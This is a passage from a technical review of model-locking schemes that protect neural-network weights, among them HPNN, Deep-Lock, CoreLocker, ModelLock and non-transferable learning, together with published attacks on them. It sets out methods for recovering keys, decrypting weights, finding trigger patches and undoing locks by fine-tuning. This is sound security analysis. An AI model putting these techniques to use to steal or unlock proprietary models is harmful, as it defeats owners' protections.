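The attack works through the network one layer at a time. For each locked neuron, the attacker first finds an input for which w·x + b is exactly zero. This is easy because they have the weights and already know the key bits of earlier layers. They then look for a small change to the input that raises this neuron's sum and leaves every other sum in the layer unchanged. If the key bit is 0, the raised sum is positive, so it passes through the ReLU and the device's output changes. If the bit is 1, the lock flips the raised sum to negative, so the ReLU blocks it and the output stays the same. Lowering the sum has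 the opposite effect, so the attacker can use it to check the result.

Sometimes no such change exists, for instance when a layer has more neurons than an earlier one. The attacker then treats the remaining key bits as adjustable numbers between −1 and 1 and trains them, with the weights frozen, until the copy's outputs match the device's. This can leave some bits wrong, so the attacker checks each finished layer. If the bits are right, the device's output changes slope at the inputs where the copy predicts that neurons in the next layer switch on or off. If it doesn't, the attacker flips the least certain bits and tries again.

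Li and colleagues locked four kinds of network with HPNN and recovered every bit of every key. The table gives the longest key they tried on each kind. The wrong-key accuracy is an average over 16 random wrong keys.

| Network and dataset | Key bits | Right key | Wrong key | Queries to the device | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
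| LeNet, MNIST | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 112 minutes |

Once the attacker knows the key, L(n) is zero for any number of labels n, so they gain as much as they would from the unlocked model. A test that only fine-tunes the locked model can't detect this weakness, however much data the tester uses.

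The wrong-key column also shows that a random wrong key lowered accuracy by less than one point on the two larger networks, so a thief with no labels, device or key could have used the ResNet at about 95% accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues' drops of 73 to 80 points came from a different arrangement. In the hardware design that the review describes, every neuron has a key bit, though many neurons share the same bit, whereas Li and colleagues locked at most 196 neurons in networks with many more. HPNN's protection therefore depends heavily on how much of the network the key covers.

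Failing to find a key isn't always evidence that a lock is secure. Li and colleagues tried to learn the whole ResNet key at once by training, but recovered only 57% of its bits, hardly better than guessing. The bits affected the output so little that training got almost no signal about them, and for the same reason an attacker who only wanted accuracy didn't need them.

Li and colleagues suggested that future designs should put key bits in the accelerator's computing units, so that the bits depend more on each other and matter more to the output. *LLA* (2025) takes this direction for generative models. In these models, a few unusually large internal values, called outliers, matter far more than the rest. An attacker can therefore flip or mute each locked neuron in turn, see how much the output suffers, and concentrate on the few that matter most. LLA swaps neurons between positions and then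 applies a rotation, which spreads a large value over several dimensions. For example, rotating the pair (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (5.7, 5.7). Each key bit then has a similar effect, and good output requires getting as many of them right as possible. The design is meant to hinder attackers who query a working device and follow gradients, which is part of how Li and colleagues broke HPNN.

EdgePro, a relative of HPNN described by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) in *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*, trains the network to give wrong answers without a secret. The secret is a random selection of neurons, a fixed value for each, and a scale factor for each layer. The owner trains with the right labels while holding the chosen neurons at their secret values, and with random wrong labels while leaving them free. Chen and colleagues reported that the lock was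 robust in tests against fine-tuning, pruning and attempts to find the secret neurons. However, the fixed values don't depend on the input, so their combined effect on the next layer is a constant. An attacker who knows the design could fit a constant and a scale factor for each layer, which should take far fewer labels than retraining the network, although the attacker would also have to work out which neurons to hold.

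### Deep-Lock: encrypting every weight

Alam and colleagues wanted a lock that didn't interfere with training. Deep-Lock takes a finished network and encrypts each of its weights separately. A procedure called a key schedule expands one master key into a different key kᵢ for each weight wᵢ, and the locked weight is

wᵢ′ = Sbox[wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ].

Here ⊕ is XOR, which flips each bit of wᵢ where kᵢ has a 1. The S-box (substitution box) is a fixed table that replaces each pattern of bits with another. Alam and colleagues used the S-box and key schedule of AES, a standard encryption method. A user with the master key can reverse both steps.

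Suppose the owner stores a weight of 0.75 as a 32-bit number. Its first byte, which holds the sign and most of the exponent, is 3F in hexadecimal. XORing it with a key byte of 6C gives 53, which the AES table replaces with ED. The weight is now a negative number with a magnitude of at least 2.5 × 10²⁷, whatever the other three bytes are.

An encrypted weight has no useful relation to the original for someone without the key, whereas HPNN's sign flips leave the sizes of the weights unchanged. A thief without the key still gets the architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of the layers. Alam and colleagues note that most companies use published architectures, so even that may be worth little to the thief.

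In tests on small networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the locked models did no better than chance with 100 random wrong keys. When an attacker had 10% of the training data, as in the HPNN attack, accuracy stayed at chance throughout fine-tuning.

A thief with 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images could have trained the same network from random weights and reached far more than 10% accuracy, but Alam and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Their experiment shows that the encrypted weights are a worse starting point than random ones, probably because many of them are extremely large and training changes weights in small steps. It doesn't show that Deep-Lock stops a thief with 10% of the data from getting a good classifier. The thief does best to discard the weights and keep the architecture, so the gain from stealing the weights is about zero at every label budget, which is the most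 a lock can achieve for an owner who wants to protect what the network learned.

The encryption may be easier to attack than the fine-tuning result suggests. The S-box is public, so a thief can undo it and recover wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ, each weight XORed with its key. Anyone who knows an original weight can then work out its key. If the owner fine-tuned a public model and left some layers unchanged, the thief could look up thousands of original weights in the public model. In 128-bit AES, one complete round key is enough to run the key schedule backwards to the master key, which would decrypt every weight without any labelled data. Alam and colleagues tested random keys and fine-tuning, but not this attack.

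Deep-Lock decrypts the weights for every query, and Alam and colleagues argue that this never leaves an unlocked model in memory to steal. One reader of *Preventing AI Misuse* objected that the decrypted weights and the key must still be in the untrusted device's memory at some point. The repeated decryption also slowed the model, slightly on the two simpler datasets and more on CIFAR-10.

Deep-Lock needs somewhere safe to store its master key, such as a security chip. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, get the key from the hardware's behaviour instead. One of their "hard" locks counts the clock cycles a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly and uses the count to scramble the weights. Two different graphics cards built on the same chip, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, gave the same count, so a thief with either card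 could open a model locked to the other. The count also has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, far fewer than a normal encryption key. Their "soft" locks fine-tune a model to work well at one level of numerical precision or sparsity (the share of weights set to zero) and badly at another that unauthorised hardware would need to run it efficiently. They estimate that reversing a soft lock takes about as much work as fine-tuning the model. They state that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own, and they exclude attackers with physical access to the authorised hardware.

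### CoreLocker: keeping back the most important weights

An owner who can't rely on special hardware can remove some weights before release and give them only to customers. In *CoreLocker* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the removed weights are the key, and putting them back restores the original model exactly.

How much accuracy the network loses depends heavily on which weights the owner removes. For an image network, CoreLocker ranks the filters (small groups of weights that each detect one pattern) by the sum of their absolute values, and removes those with the highest sums. The owner can also rank them by the scaling factors in the network's normalisation layers, which is quicker. Neither method needs training data or retraining. When Wang, Ma and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 5%, the accuracy of a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.7% to 10%, which is chance. Removing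 a random 5% left it at 85.2%. The owner can also remove less and give away the weakened network as a demonstration. Removing 0.5% left a ResNet with roughly 50% to 55% accuracy.

The fine-tuning attack targeted three networks that each scored about 10% on CIFAR-10 once locked. The attacker had 5% or 10% of the training data.

| Network | Original | After attack, 2,500 labels | After attack, 5,000 labels |
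|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | 94.0% | about 27% | about 34% |
| ResNet-164 | 94.7% | about 26% | about 35% |
| VGG-19 | 93.5% | about 25% | about 40% |

The results varied a lot over three trials, with standard deviations of 4 to 9 points. Wang and colleagues concluded that CoreLocker is resilient even to an attacker with 10% of the data, which they considered more than most attackers would have.

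CoreLocker's threat model limits the attacker's data because someone with plenty could train a competitive model alone. But the paper doesn't measure how well this attacker could do alone with 2,500 or 5,000 labels. The HPNN experiment gives a rough idea, since a thief with the same number of CIFAR-10 labels reached 78.53%, apparently from a starting point no better than random weights. An attacker who gets 35% from CoreLocker's weights would probably have done about twice as well by ignoring them. The two experiments may have used different networks, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

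A weak attack seems a more likely explanation for the low figures in the table than the remaining 95% of a very good network being a worse starting point than random weights, though that is possible. The missing filters are zeros, so an attacker who knows the design can see where they were. They could keep the surviving filters, restart only the missing ones from random values, and readjust the normalisation layers, which the loss of the largest filters must have thrown off. The first and last layers are intact, because CoreLocker removes nothing from them. The figures are only lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, and they are below what training from scratch would probably give, so they are very weak evidence of how well the lock works.

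The other attack Wang and colleagues tried was pruning, which removes weights in the hope of removing whatever the owner corrupted. On Fashion-MNIST it recovered at most about one point of accuracy. This was to be expected, since CoreLocker withholds weights instead of corrupting them, and pruning removes even more.

### Models split between open memory and an enclave

Some owners want to withhold part of a model from customers too. They can use an enclave, or trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the device's user and operating system can't read. Running a whole network inside an enclave is slow, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of the delay to constantly moving data between protected and ordinary memory. Owners often compromise by putting a few layers or weights in the enclave and running the rest on a fast graphics processor, where anyone who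 controls the device can copy them.

*Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022) studied how many weights an owner needs to hide through encryption, using networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker sees the remaining weights and replaces the hidden ones with zeros, random numbers or an average value. Hiding 10% of the weights already made the model much less accurate for this attacker, and beyond 20% the attacker's advantage became insignificant, even in the worst of ten runs. However, the attacker doesn't train the missing weights on labelled data and has no other network to borrow weights from.

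*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) considers a much better-equipped attacker, who has the public pre-trained model that the protected one was made from. Companies often make a model by fine-tuning a public one on private data, so each layer of the public model is a good first approximation to the matching layer in the enclave. Suppose a network has ten layers and the enclave hides the last two. The attacker copies the first eight from open memory, takes the last two from the public model, and trains the combination on a small number of inputs that the protected device has labelled. They only have to learn the changes that the owner's fine-tuning made to the hidden layers.

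The study tested this attack on several existing ways of splitting a model, such as hiding the early layers, the late layers or the largest weights. It compared them with exposing everything and with putting everything in the enclave. The existing splits leaked far more than their designers had assumed, and they were also vulnerable to attacks that work out whether a particular record was in the private training data. Hiding more layers helped, but the best compromise between security and speed changed with the network and the dataset, so an owner couldn't find a safe split once and reuse it. The Austrian software research centre SCCH (2024) also identified fine-tuning as a major threat to partly encrypted models.

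Instead of stealing the exposed layers, the attacker could fine-tune the public model on the same labelled data, so the attacker gains only from what those layers learned from the owner's private data. If the owner fine-tunes the whole network before splitting it, nearly every exposed layer will have learned something from that data.

*No Privacy Left Outside* proposes a remedy, TEESlice, which splits the model before training. The owner freezes a public network, attaches small private slices to it, and trains only the slices on the private data. Only the slices need the enclave's protection. The public part runs on the graphics processor, where the attacker can copy it but gets nothing they couldn't have downloaded, so the exposed weights add nothing to the attacker's gain at any label budget. The attacker can still send inputs to the device and learn from its answers, as they could if the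 whole model were in the enclave. TEESlice is designed to match that level of protection with much less computation inside the enclave and no loss of accuracy. An owner who has already fine-tuned a model would have to train again to use TEESlice.

Some newer schemes, such as the one in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, still choose which weights to hide after the model is finished. If a closely related public model is available, the attacker in *No Privacy Left Outside* can replace the hidden weights with the corresponding public ones without knowing how the owner chose which to hide.

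## ModelLock and other locks opened by a change to the input image

An owner can also publish every weight and use a secret change to the input image as the key. The network then works properly only on images that the user has changed in this way, so the lock needs no special hardware or protected memory. An attacker can search for the secret change or retrain the network to work without it.

### How ModelLock works

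ModelLock is for an owner who downloads a public pre-trained model and fine-tunes it on private data. Gao and colleagues had in mind owners who rent a training service, where somebody might leak the finished model to a competitor.

The key is a short text prompt such as "with oil pastel". To choose one, the owner shows a few training images to GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, and asks it for painting styles and for objects that have nothing to do with the pictures. The owner then picks 95% of the training images at random and edits each one with a diffusion model, an image generator that can change a picture according to a text instruction. The training image is a blend of the original x and the edited version G(x, prompt):

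x′ = (1 − γ)·x + γ·G(x, prompt),

where γ sets how much of the edit shows. These images keep their correct labels. The other 5% stay clean, and the owner gives them all a wrong label. In classification this is an extra class that doesn't exist in the real task, so a model for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 gets an eleventh.

Finally, the owner fine-tunes the public model f on the mixture, minimising the sum of two average errors:

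E[ℓ(f(x), y′)] + E[ℓ(f(x′), y)].

The first average is over the clean images x with their wrong labels y′, and it trains the model to fail on unedited images. The second is over the edited images x′ with their true labels y, and it trains the model to do the real task. A customer using the finished model has to edit each new image in the same way, which requires the prompt, the diffusion model and its settings.

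Gao and colleagues locked models built from four public encoders, using one style prompt and one prompt that added an object to the background. Average accuracy on clean images was 93.94% without a lock and 5.72% with one. Editing the images with the right prompt raised the locked models' average accuracy to 92.28%. The lock was less effective on some tasks.

| Task and type of prompt | No lock | Locked, no key | Locked, with key |
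|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, style | 98.83% | 0.00% | 98.02% |
| Pets (photographs of cats and dogs), style | 92.97% | 15.07% | 92.12% |
| Pets, added object | 92.97% | 37.97% | 91.80% |
| Detecting objects in street scenes, style (AP) | 43.8 | 0.5 | 38.8 |
| Diagnosis from chest X-rays, style (AUROC) | 0.840 | 0.702 | 0.827 |

AUROC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, and guessing scores 0.5. The locked X-ray model therefore kept about 59% of the original's advantage over guessing. Gao and colleagues consider the lock effective, but a thief could use the model as a rough diagnostic tool without attacking it.

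The strength of the lock also depended on the key. On Pets, prompts made of meaningless characters left one model with over 50% accuracy on clean images. A five-by-five-pixel patch, of the kind used to hide triggers in networks, did not lock the model at all, and accuracy was 92.64% with or without it. A fixed pattern blended over the whole picture reduced accuracy on clean images to 5.42%, a stronger lock than the oil-pastel prompt produced. Gao and colleagues still prefer diffusion edits, because anyone who saw a leaked training image would notice a fixed pattern.

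### Guessing the prompt

Gao and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on Pets in which the attacker knows the diffusion model and its settings but not the prompt. Easily guessed prompts, including other styles and random objects, gave the attacker an average accuracy of 62.82% on a style-locked model. The owner can make guessing harder by adding LoRA weights that change the diffusion model's output. When the attacker didn't have those weights, guessed prompts gave only 6.46% accuracy.

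A second attacker shows GPT-4V ten edited images that leaked from the training set and asks what prompt might have produced them. The suggested prompts unlocked 68.48% on average, or 37.19% when the owner had used LoRA weights.

These averages make the lock look stronger than it is, since an attacker would try every suggested prompt and keep the best. With LoRA weights, the five suggested prompts gave 7.69%, 7.93%, 30.25%, 61.30% and 78.79%. Without them, the best of five gave 79.31%. The LoRA weights lowered the average by 31 points but the best result by only half a point. To find the best prompt, the attacker could test each one on labelled images, and about a hundred would usually be enough to tell 79% from 61%. If the locked model puts clean images in the extra class, the attacker may not need labels, and could instead choose the prompt that moves the most images out of that class.

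The LoRA weights may not be very secret either, because Gao and colleagues recommend downloading them from public sites, where an attacker could also get them and try each set in turn. They also say stronger searches for the prompt, such as repeated optimisation, need further study.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

An attacker with labelled photographs could ignore the prompt and fine-tune the locked model on clean images. Gao and colleagues say this wouldn't easily work without the private data, because the model learned from a completely different distribution of images. They report no test of this attack in the main text or the supplement.

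The supplement gives a reason to doubt their explanation. It describes the edited images as only slightly different from the originals, and for some prompts as nearly indistinguishable. Features that recognise a cat's ear in a faintly pastel photograph should mostly work on the ordinary photograph too. Fine-tuning would then only have to undo the rule that assigns clean images to the extra class, which probably takes far fewer labels than learning the task.

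An attack that needs no labels may also be possible. The locked CIFAR-10 model scored 0.00% on clean images, where random guessing would score 10%, so it presumably puts nearly all of them in the eleventh class. An attacker who knows the design could delete that output and choose the class with the highest score among the other ten. Gao and colleagues don't report trying this. It might work poorly, since the owner never trained the model to rank the real classes on clean images, but it would take only a few minutes to test.

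Another lock, SSAT, trains a network to label each clean image as the next class, so that class 3 becomes class 4. *IDEA* (2024), which presents a rival lock, measured SSAT's accuracy without the key at 0.60% on CIFAR-10 and pointed out that a small set of labelled images reveals the rule. Ten labelled images, one per class, could be enough for an attacker to correct nearly all of these systematic errors, so accuracy near chance is safer for the owner than accuracy near zero.

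Few attacks on these locks have been published. *Turn Passive to Active* (2023), a survey of locks that control who may use a model, said that research on bypassing them was still lacking. Another survey, *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), lists ModelLock as a representative example of model locking. It describes the family of model-locking methods as small compared with watermarking, which hides a mark in a model so that its owner can identify it.

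*IDEA* contains the closest test of fine-tuning. Its key is a string of bits that a small network hides invisibly in each image. The owner trains one good model for images with the right key and two useless ones for images with a wrong key or none, then trains a single network to imitate all three. The researchers fine-tuned the locked networks on 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the clean training images. Accuracy rose with each increase, but even at 20% it stayed well below the unlocked model's.

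But that unlocked model had learned from all the labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether the attacker gained anything. With the 20% share, the attacker had 1,000 labelled images for each class of CIFAR-10, but only about 14 for each of the 101 categories in Caltech-101.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a simpler version of the lock that imitated only the three models' final answers, not their inner layers. Fine-tuning recovered more accuracy from this version. Its early layers still produced useful features for images without the key, so they needed almost no adjustment. ModelLock's loss also depends only on final answers, so it seems likely to have the same weakness.

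*Context is the Key* (2024) provides less direct evidence from vision transformers, a common type of image network, with hidden triggers. Fine-tuning these networks for five passes over 1%, 10% or 100% of a clean dataset tended to weaken the triggers, and eliminated them on simpler tasks such as removing rain from photographs. A thief instead wants to make clean images work, but both cases involve retraining a network that treats altered images differently from ordinary ones.

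### The public model the owner started from

Anyone can download the pre-trained model that a ModelLock owner started from, and an attacker with labelled data can fine-tune it exactly as the owner did. The right baseline for judging what an attacker gains by breaking the lock is therefore fine-tuning the public model, rather than training from scratch.

Suppose the owner has N private labels and the attacker has n labels of the same kind. Let P(n) be the accuracy of the public model after fine-tuning on n labels. Someone who stole the owner's model without a lock and trained it further on their own data would reach about P(N + n), since the model would have learned from both sets. The unlocked model is therefore worth about

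P(N + n) − P(n)

to this attacker. This is G(n) + L(n), and it depends only on what the owner's private data added.

When n is zero, the difference is nearly the whole accuracy of the owner's model, unless some public model can already do the task without labels. It shrinks as n grows, because each further label helps less. When n equals N, the attacker can match the owner without stealing anything. The "no lock" figures that Gao and colleagues report are values of P(N). A public model fine-tuned on all the Pets labels scored 92.97%, so an attacker with that many labels could gain at most about 7 points from any stolen model. On CIFAR-10 the score was 98.83%, which limits the gain to about 1 point. Even if an attacker with all the labels completely undid ModelLock by fine-tuning, the owner would have lost very little.

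ModelLock therefore matters most against attackers with few labels, and the prompt attacks suit them well. One such attacker might get 79% on Pets with a suggested prompt. If the public model would reach 65% with that attacker's labels, the gain is 14 points, but if it would reach 85%, the locked model is useless to them. The 65% and 85% are hypothetical, because Gao and colleagues measured the public models only with full training sets. Measuring P(n) from ten labels upwards would take little work and would show which attackers the lock needs to stop.

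The lock protects more when the owner has trained the encoder privately and never released it, because the attacker's alternative is then the best public encoder, which may be much worse.

### Adding a lock without retraining

An owner can add the lock designed by Sutton and colleagues to any suitable network after training, including one the owner built privately, without any training data. In the simplest version, the owner replaces one filter in a fairly early layer with a detector whose weights point in a random direction, then searches for a small patch of pixels that makes the detector respond strongly. One filter in each later layer passes the detector's signal along to the final layer, which computes a score for each class.

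That layer normally adds a fixed number to each score, and these numbers form its bias, b. The owner replaces b with a random vector d, the disruptor. If the signal has strength a when the patch is present, the owner also gives it the weights (b − d)/a. For a signal of strength s, the final layer then adds

d + s·(b − d)/a.

With the patch, s = a and the sum is b, as in the original model. Without it, s = 0 and the sum is d. For two classes with b = (0, 1), d = (9, −4) and a = 10, the weights are (−0.9, 0.5). Without the patch, the sum adds 9 to the first class's score and subtracts 4 from the second's, so the model nearly always picks the first.

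This version doesn't suit object detection, where the part of the network that processes a small object may not receive input from the corner that holds the patch. A second version uses a squeeze-and-excite block, which averages each channel of features over the whole image and uses the averages to rescale the channels, so the patch can affect the features for every part of the image. In tests on image classifiers and object detectors, performance with the patch was generally close to that of the original models.

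Sutton and colleagues also prove two limits on how often an ordinary image could trigger the detector by accident. The first shows that a detector chosen at random is unlikely to trigger falsely when the features have many dimensions but natural images vary mostly along a few of them, because a random direction will almost always miss those few. The second applies to a detector already in place and is calculated from the number of false triggers on test data. With none in 2,000 independent examples, it guarantees a rate below about 4.3%, and more examples would tighten the guarantee. In their staining experiments, which used the same kind of detector to mark a model's owner, no ordinary image set off the detector more strongly than the patch. Both limits cover only accidental triggers, so they don't apply to an attacker who deliberately searches for a working patch, as the owner did.

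Sutton and colleagues say pruning won't help the attacker. Removing the detector leaves the model permanently locked, because nothing can switch off the disruptor. Removing the disruptor doesn't help much either, because it replaced the original bias, which nobody can recover without knowing the signal strength a. They also report in their appendix that standard pruning of small weights had relatively little effect on the detector's response.

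But an attacker who finds the altered weights in the final layer can read both d and (b − d)/a from the published model, and then needs only the single number a to calculate b. They could try different values of a and keep the one that works best on a few labelled images. They could also find the detector and optimise a patch for it, which needs no labels. Sutton and colleagues accept that a practical lock needs obfuscation, and suggest disguising the altered weights with small random values and using several detectors and disruptors. That would make the search harder, but they don't measure by how much.

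An attacker may not need to find anything, because in the simplest version the disruptor acts only in the final layer, and altering one filter per layer leaves nearly all the encoder's features unchanged. The attacker can discard the final layer and train a new head on those features. The locked model should then do about as well as the unlocked one after the same probing, which would put L(n) near zero at almost any label budget. If the encoder is private and good, G(n) could be large for an attacker with few labels. This is an inference from the design, although the results for the simpler version of *IDEA* support the idea that intact layers make retraining easier. A disruptor in the middle of the network would corrupt the features that reach the head, so the attacker would have to repair that block too.

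Sutton and colleagues analyse whether the detector survives fine-tuning. They prove that false triggers stay rare if fine-tuning changes the detector's response to each image by at most a small amount. This helps an owner who wants to prove where a model came from, but whether the detector still works doesn't matter to a thief who has trained a new head.

### A lock with a certificate

*Authority Backdoor* locks a model with a trigger of three pixels by three, derived from tiny manufacturing differences in a chip. The owner trains the network on images with the trigger and their right labels, and on clean images with random wrong labels. An adjustable factor gives the clean images extra weight in the loss. The extra weight may explain why this small trigger locked the model when the five-pixel patch in the ModelLock tests did not. A ResNet-18 locked this way scored 94.13% on CIFAR-10 with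 the trigger and 6.02% without it.

The researchers first tried two standard methods for finding hidden triggers, which recovered at most 37% accuracy. Those methods look for a trigger that sends every image to the same class, and this lock has none. The researchers then designed an attack for it. They kept the weights frozen and trained a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how much of the pattern covers each pixel:

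x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

They adjusted a pattern and a mask until the network gave the true labels for a set of test images. On CIFAR-10, the trigger they found worked as well as the real one. They didn't vary the number of labelled images, so it isn't clear how few would be enough, but the pattern and mask together have only about 4,000 adjustable numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with millions in the network.

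To block this attack, the researchers used randomised smoothing. The owner trains the network on images with random noise added, and the final answer is a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. If the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, no change to the image smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.9 and p = 90%, R is about 1.15, measured as the length of the change across all pixel values. The results for ResNet-18 were as follows.

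| Dataset | No lock | Plain lock: real trigger | Plain lock: found trigger | Smoothed lock: real trigger | Smoothed lock: found trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.23% | 94.13% | 94.26% | 78.48% | 14.18% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.06% | 98.55% | 97.62% | 62.75% | 14.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.27% | 53.03% | 14.10% | 18.52% | 12.86% |

Smoothing defeated this particular search but greatly reduced customers' accuracy, to 78.48% on CIFAR-10. That is almost exactly what the HPNN thief reached by fine-tuning with 5,000 labels, a tenth of the training data. The networks may differ, but it seems that someone with that much data could do about as well as a paying customer without having the model at all.

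The certificate also can't rule out that an attacker will find a working trigger. Wherever the real trigger changes the model's answer, it must change the image by at least R. The guarantee doesn't cover changes that large, so a better search than the one in *Authority Backdoor* might find a trigger that works. The certificate no longer applies once an attacker changes the weights.

The researchers tested fine-tuning on only 100 clean images, using a version of the lock with extra training that penalised correct answers on clean images. Accuracy on clean images stayed below 1%. The test would be much more demanding if the attacker had 5,000 labels, or if the result were compared with a public encoder fine-tuned on the same 100 images.

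That extra training may have given attackers another way to unlock the model. A network that is right less than 1% of the time does far worse than guessing, which suggests that it still identifies the right class but gives it a low score. An attacker could try choosing the class with the lowest score instead of the highest, which would need no labels or trigger. The researchers don't report testing this.

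## Non-transferable learning, and how small fine-tuning sets undo it

Most domain locks derive from non-transferable learning (NTL), which Wang and colleagues used to make models work on a source domain and fail on a target domain. These locks have no key for an attacker to find, but later attacks restored much of the lost accuracy, some without any labelled images from the target domain.

### The loss

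NTL trains a network on both domains at once and minimises

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_T · L_dis).

These are training losses, unrelated to the L(n) that measures how much an attacker loses because of a lock. L_S is the model's average error on source images, and L_T is its average error on target images. L_dis is the distance between the encoder's features for the two domains. Training lowers the source error and, because of the minus sign, raises the product of the other two terms.

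The constant α scales that product and β caps it. Without the cap, training could keep lowering L by making the target predictions worse and worse while neglecting the source. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 1, and capped L_dis at 1, so the product can't reach β until L_T is at least 10. With the usual classification loss, an error of 10 means that the model gives the right class a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so NTL trains a model to be extremely confident in its wrong answers.

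L_dis is a scaled version of a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If s and s′ are the features of two random source images, and t and t′ those of two random target images, then

MMD = E[e^(−‖s−s′‖²)] − 2·E[e^(−‖s−t‖²)] + E[e^(−‖t−t′‖²)].

Each exponential is 1 when two images have identical features and close to 0 when their features are far apart. The MMD is therefore near zero when the domains overlap completely, and it grows as they separate. NTL trains the model to encode the domain in its features, whereas researchers who want a model to work everywhere try to remove any trace of it.

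The loss includes the distance L_dis because an owner who only raised L_T might change the head and leave the encoder mostly unchanged. Wang and colleagues warned that an attacker could then restore the target accuracy by fine-tuning the head on a few labelled target images. Multiplying the two terms prevents this, since raising L_T does not reduce the loss while L_dis is zero.

Before any attack, the lock works well on simple images. An ordinary network trained on MNIST-M, a set of handwritten digits on busy backgrounds, classified plain MNIST digits with 97.0% accuracy. Non-transferable learning (NTL) cut that to 11.7%, about the accuracy of guessing, while lowering accuracy on MNIST-M only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

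### Locking out unknown domains

An owner may not know which domains to prohibit, or may have no data from them. For these cases, Wang and colleagues designed a source-only version of NTL, which generates its own target domain. They trained an image generator on the source data, then adjusted it to produce images that still showed the right class but lay further from the source data in feature space. They used five distances, with four directions for each, and varied the direction by freezing successively larger parts of the generator during the adjustment. NTL then treats all these images as the target domain.

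The source-only version locked out most other digit sets nearly as well, but a network trained on synthetic digits still classified 39.2% of MNIST digits correctly, down from 60.4% without the lock. The generator can only produce images close to the source domain, so a real domain may fall outside the range they cover.

A 2023 variant called CUTI-domain drops the distance term and adds harder examples. It redraws each target image in the style of the source, such as its colours and textures, while keeping the object. The owner then trains the model to fail on both the original and redrawn target images.

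### Why the classes can survive

Ding and colleagues object to NTL because separating two domains doesn't necessarily mix up the classes inside either of them. They argue that a few passes of probing could bypass the lock. As a made-up example, suppose an encoder gives each picture two numbers, a and b. The source is photographs, the target is drawings, and the locked head outputs "cat" when b − a is positive.

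| Picture | Features (a, b) | b − a | Locked head's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | (0, 1) | 1 | cat |
| Photograph of a dog | (0, −1) | −1 | dog |
| Drawing of a cat | (10, 0.1) | −9.9 | dog |
| Drawing of a dog | (10, −0.1) | −10.1 | dog |

The locked model gets every photograph right and labels every drawing a dog, which is no better than guessing. But a new head that used only the sign of b would classify all the drawings correctly, and two labelled drawings could be enough to find it.

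The distance term does little to prevent this. In the example the MMD is 1.49, and merging the two kinds of drawing at (10, 0) would raise it only to 1.51, so the term gives training almost no push toward merging them. Raising L_T doesn't require mixing the classes either, because a model has to be able to tell cats from dogs to be wrong about every drawing instead of half of them.

### TransNTL: an attack with source data

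Labelled source data is often the easiest data for an attacker to get. A paying customer is likely to have some, because the model is meant to be used on source data. None of these labels are for the target task, so this attacker's label budget n is zero.

In early tests, Wang and colleagues tried six methods for removing watermarks from networks, most of which involve further training. None restored accuracy on the target, which suggested that source data was no use for breaking the lock, but these methods were not designed to attack NTL. In *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, Hong, Shen and Liu (2024) found a weakness in the lock itself and built an attack called TransNTL to exploit it.

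They first tested locked models on data from neither domain. On MNIST digits with fairly heavy random noise, an ordinary network scored 95.6%, while a network locked by NTL with MNIST as its source scored 66.1%, and one locked by CUTI-domain scored 9.1%. The locked networks had learned to fail on MNIST-M, but they also failed on noisy versions of their own source images. In both cases, they assigned nearly everything to a single class with very high confidence.

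Hong and colleagues explain this by the shape of the error around the trained weights. Small changes to the weights raise the source error steeply but hardly change the behaviour on the target. In other networks, such steepness tends to go with poor performance on unfamiliar data. The failure on the target therefore generalises to most unfamiliar images, while the good performance on the source does not.

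This gives an attacker a substitute for the missing target data. The attacker takes labelled source images x and makes altered copies p(x) by adding noise, multiplying by noise or blurring. Fine-tuning then minimises

(error on x) + λ · max over p of KL(f(p(x)), f(x)),

where KL measures how far the model's predictions f on an altered copy are from its predictions on the original, and λ sets the weight of this term. At each step the attacker uses the kind of alteration that the model handles worst. The model thus teaches itself to treat altered images as it treats clean ones. A further adjustment makes the error flatter around the weights, by minimising the worst value of this loss in a small neighbourhood instead of its value at one point.

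The table gives accuracy on the target domain when the attacker has 10% of the source data. SVHN is a set of street photographs of house numbers, and VisDA-T and VisDA-V are sets of object images.

| Source → target | Unlocked | NTL: before → after | CUTI-domain: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → other digits | 47.5% | 12.2% → 37.6% | 8.7% → 48.4% |
| SVHN → other digits | 54.7% | 10.6% → 48.2% | 10.9% → 55.3% |
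| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 68.5% | 10.1% → 49.7% | 9.9% → 62.3% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 11.1% → 60.3% | 10.2% → 65.2% |
| VisDA-T → VisDA-V | 34.0% | 5.5% → 22.5% | 10.3% → 31.2% |

CUTI-domain, the newer lock, did worse in every row. In three of them the attacked model beat the unlocked one, probably because training on noisy and blurred copies helps any model handle unfamiliar images. A fair estimate of how much the lock reduced the attacked model's performance would require giving the unlocked model the same extra training.

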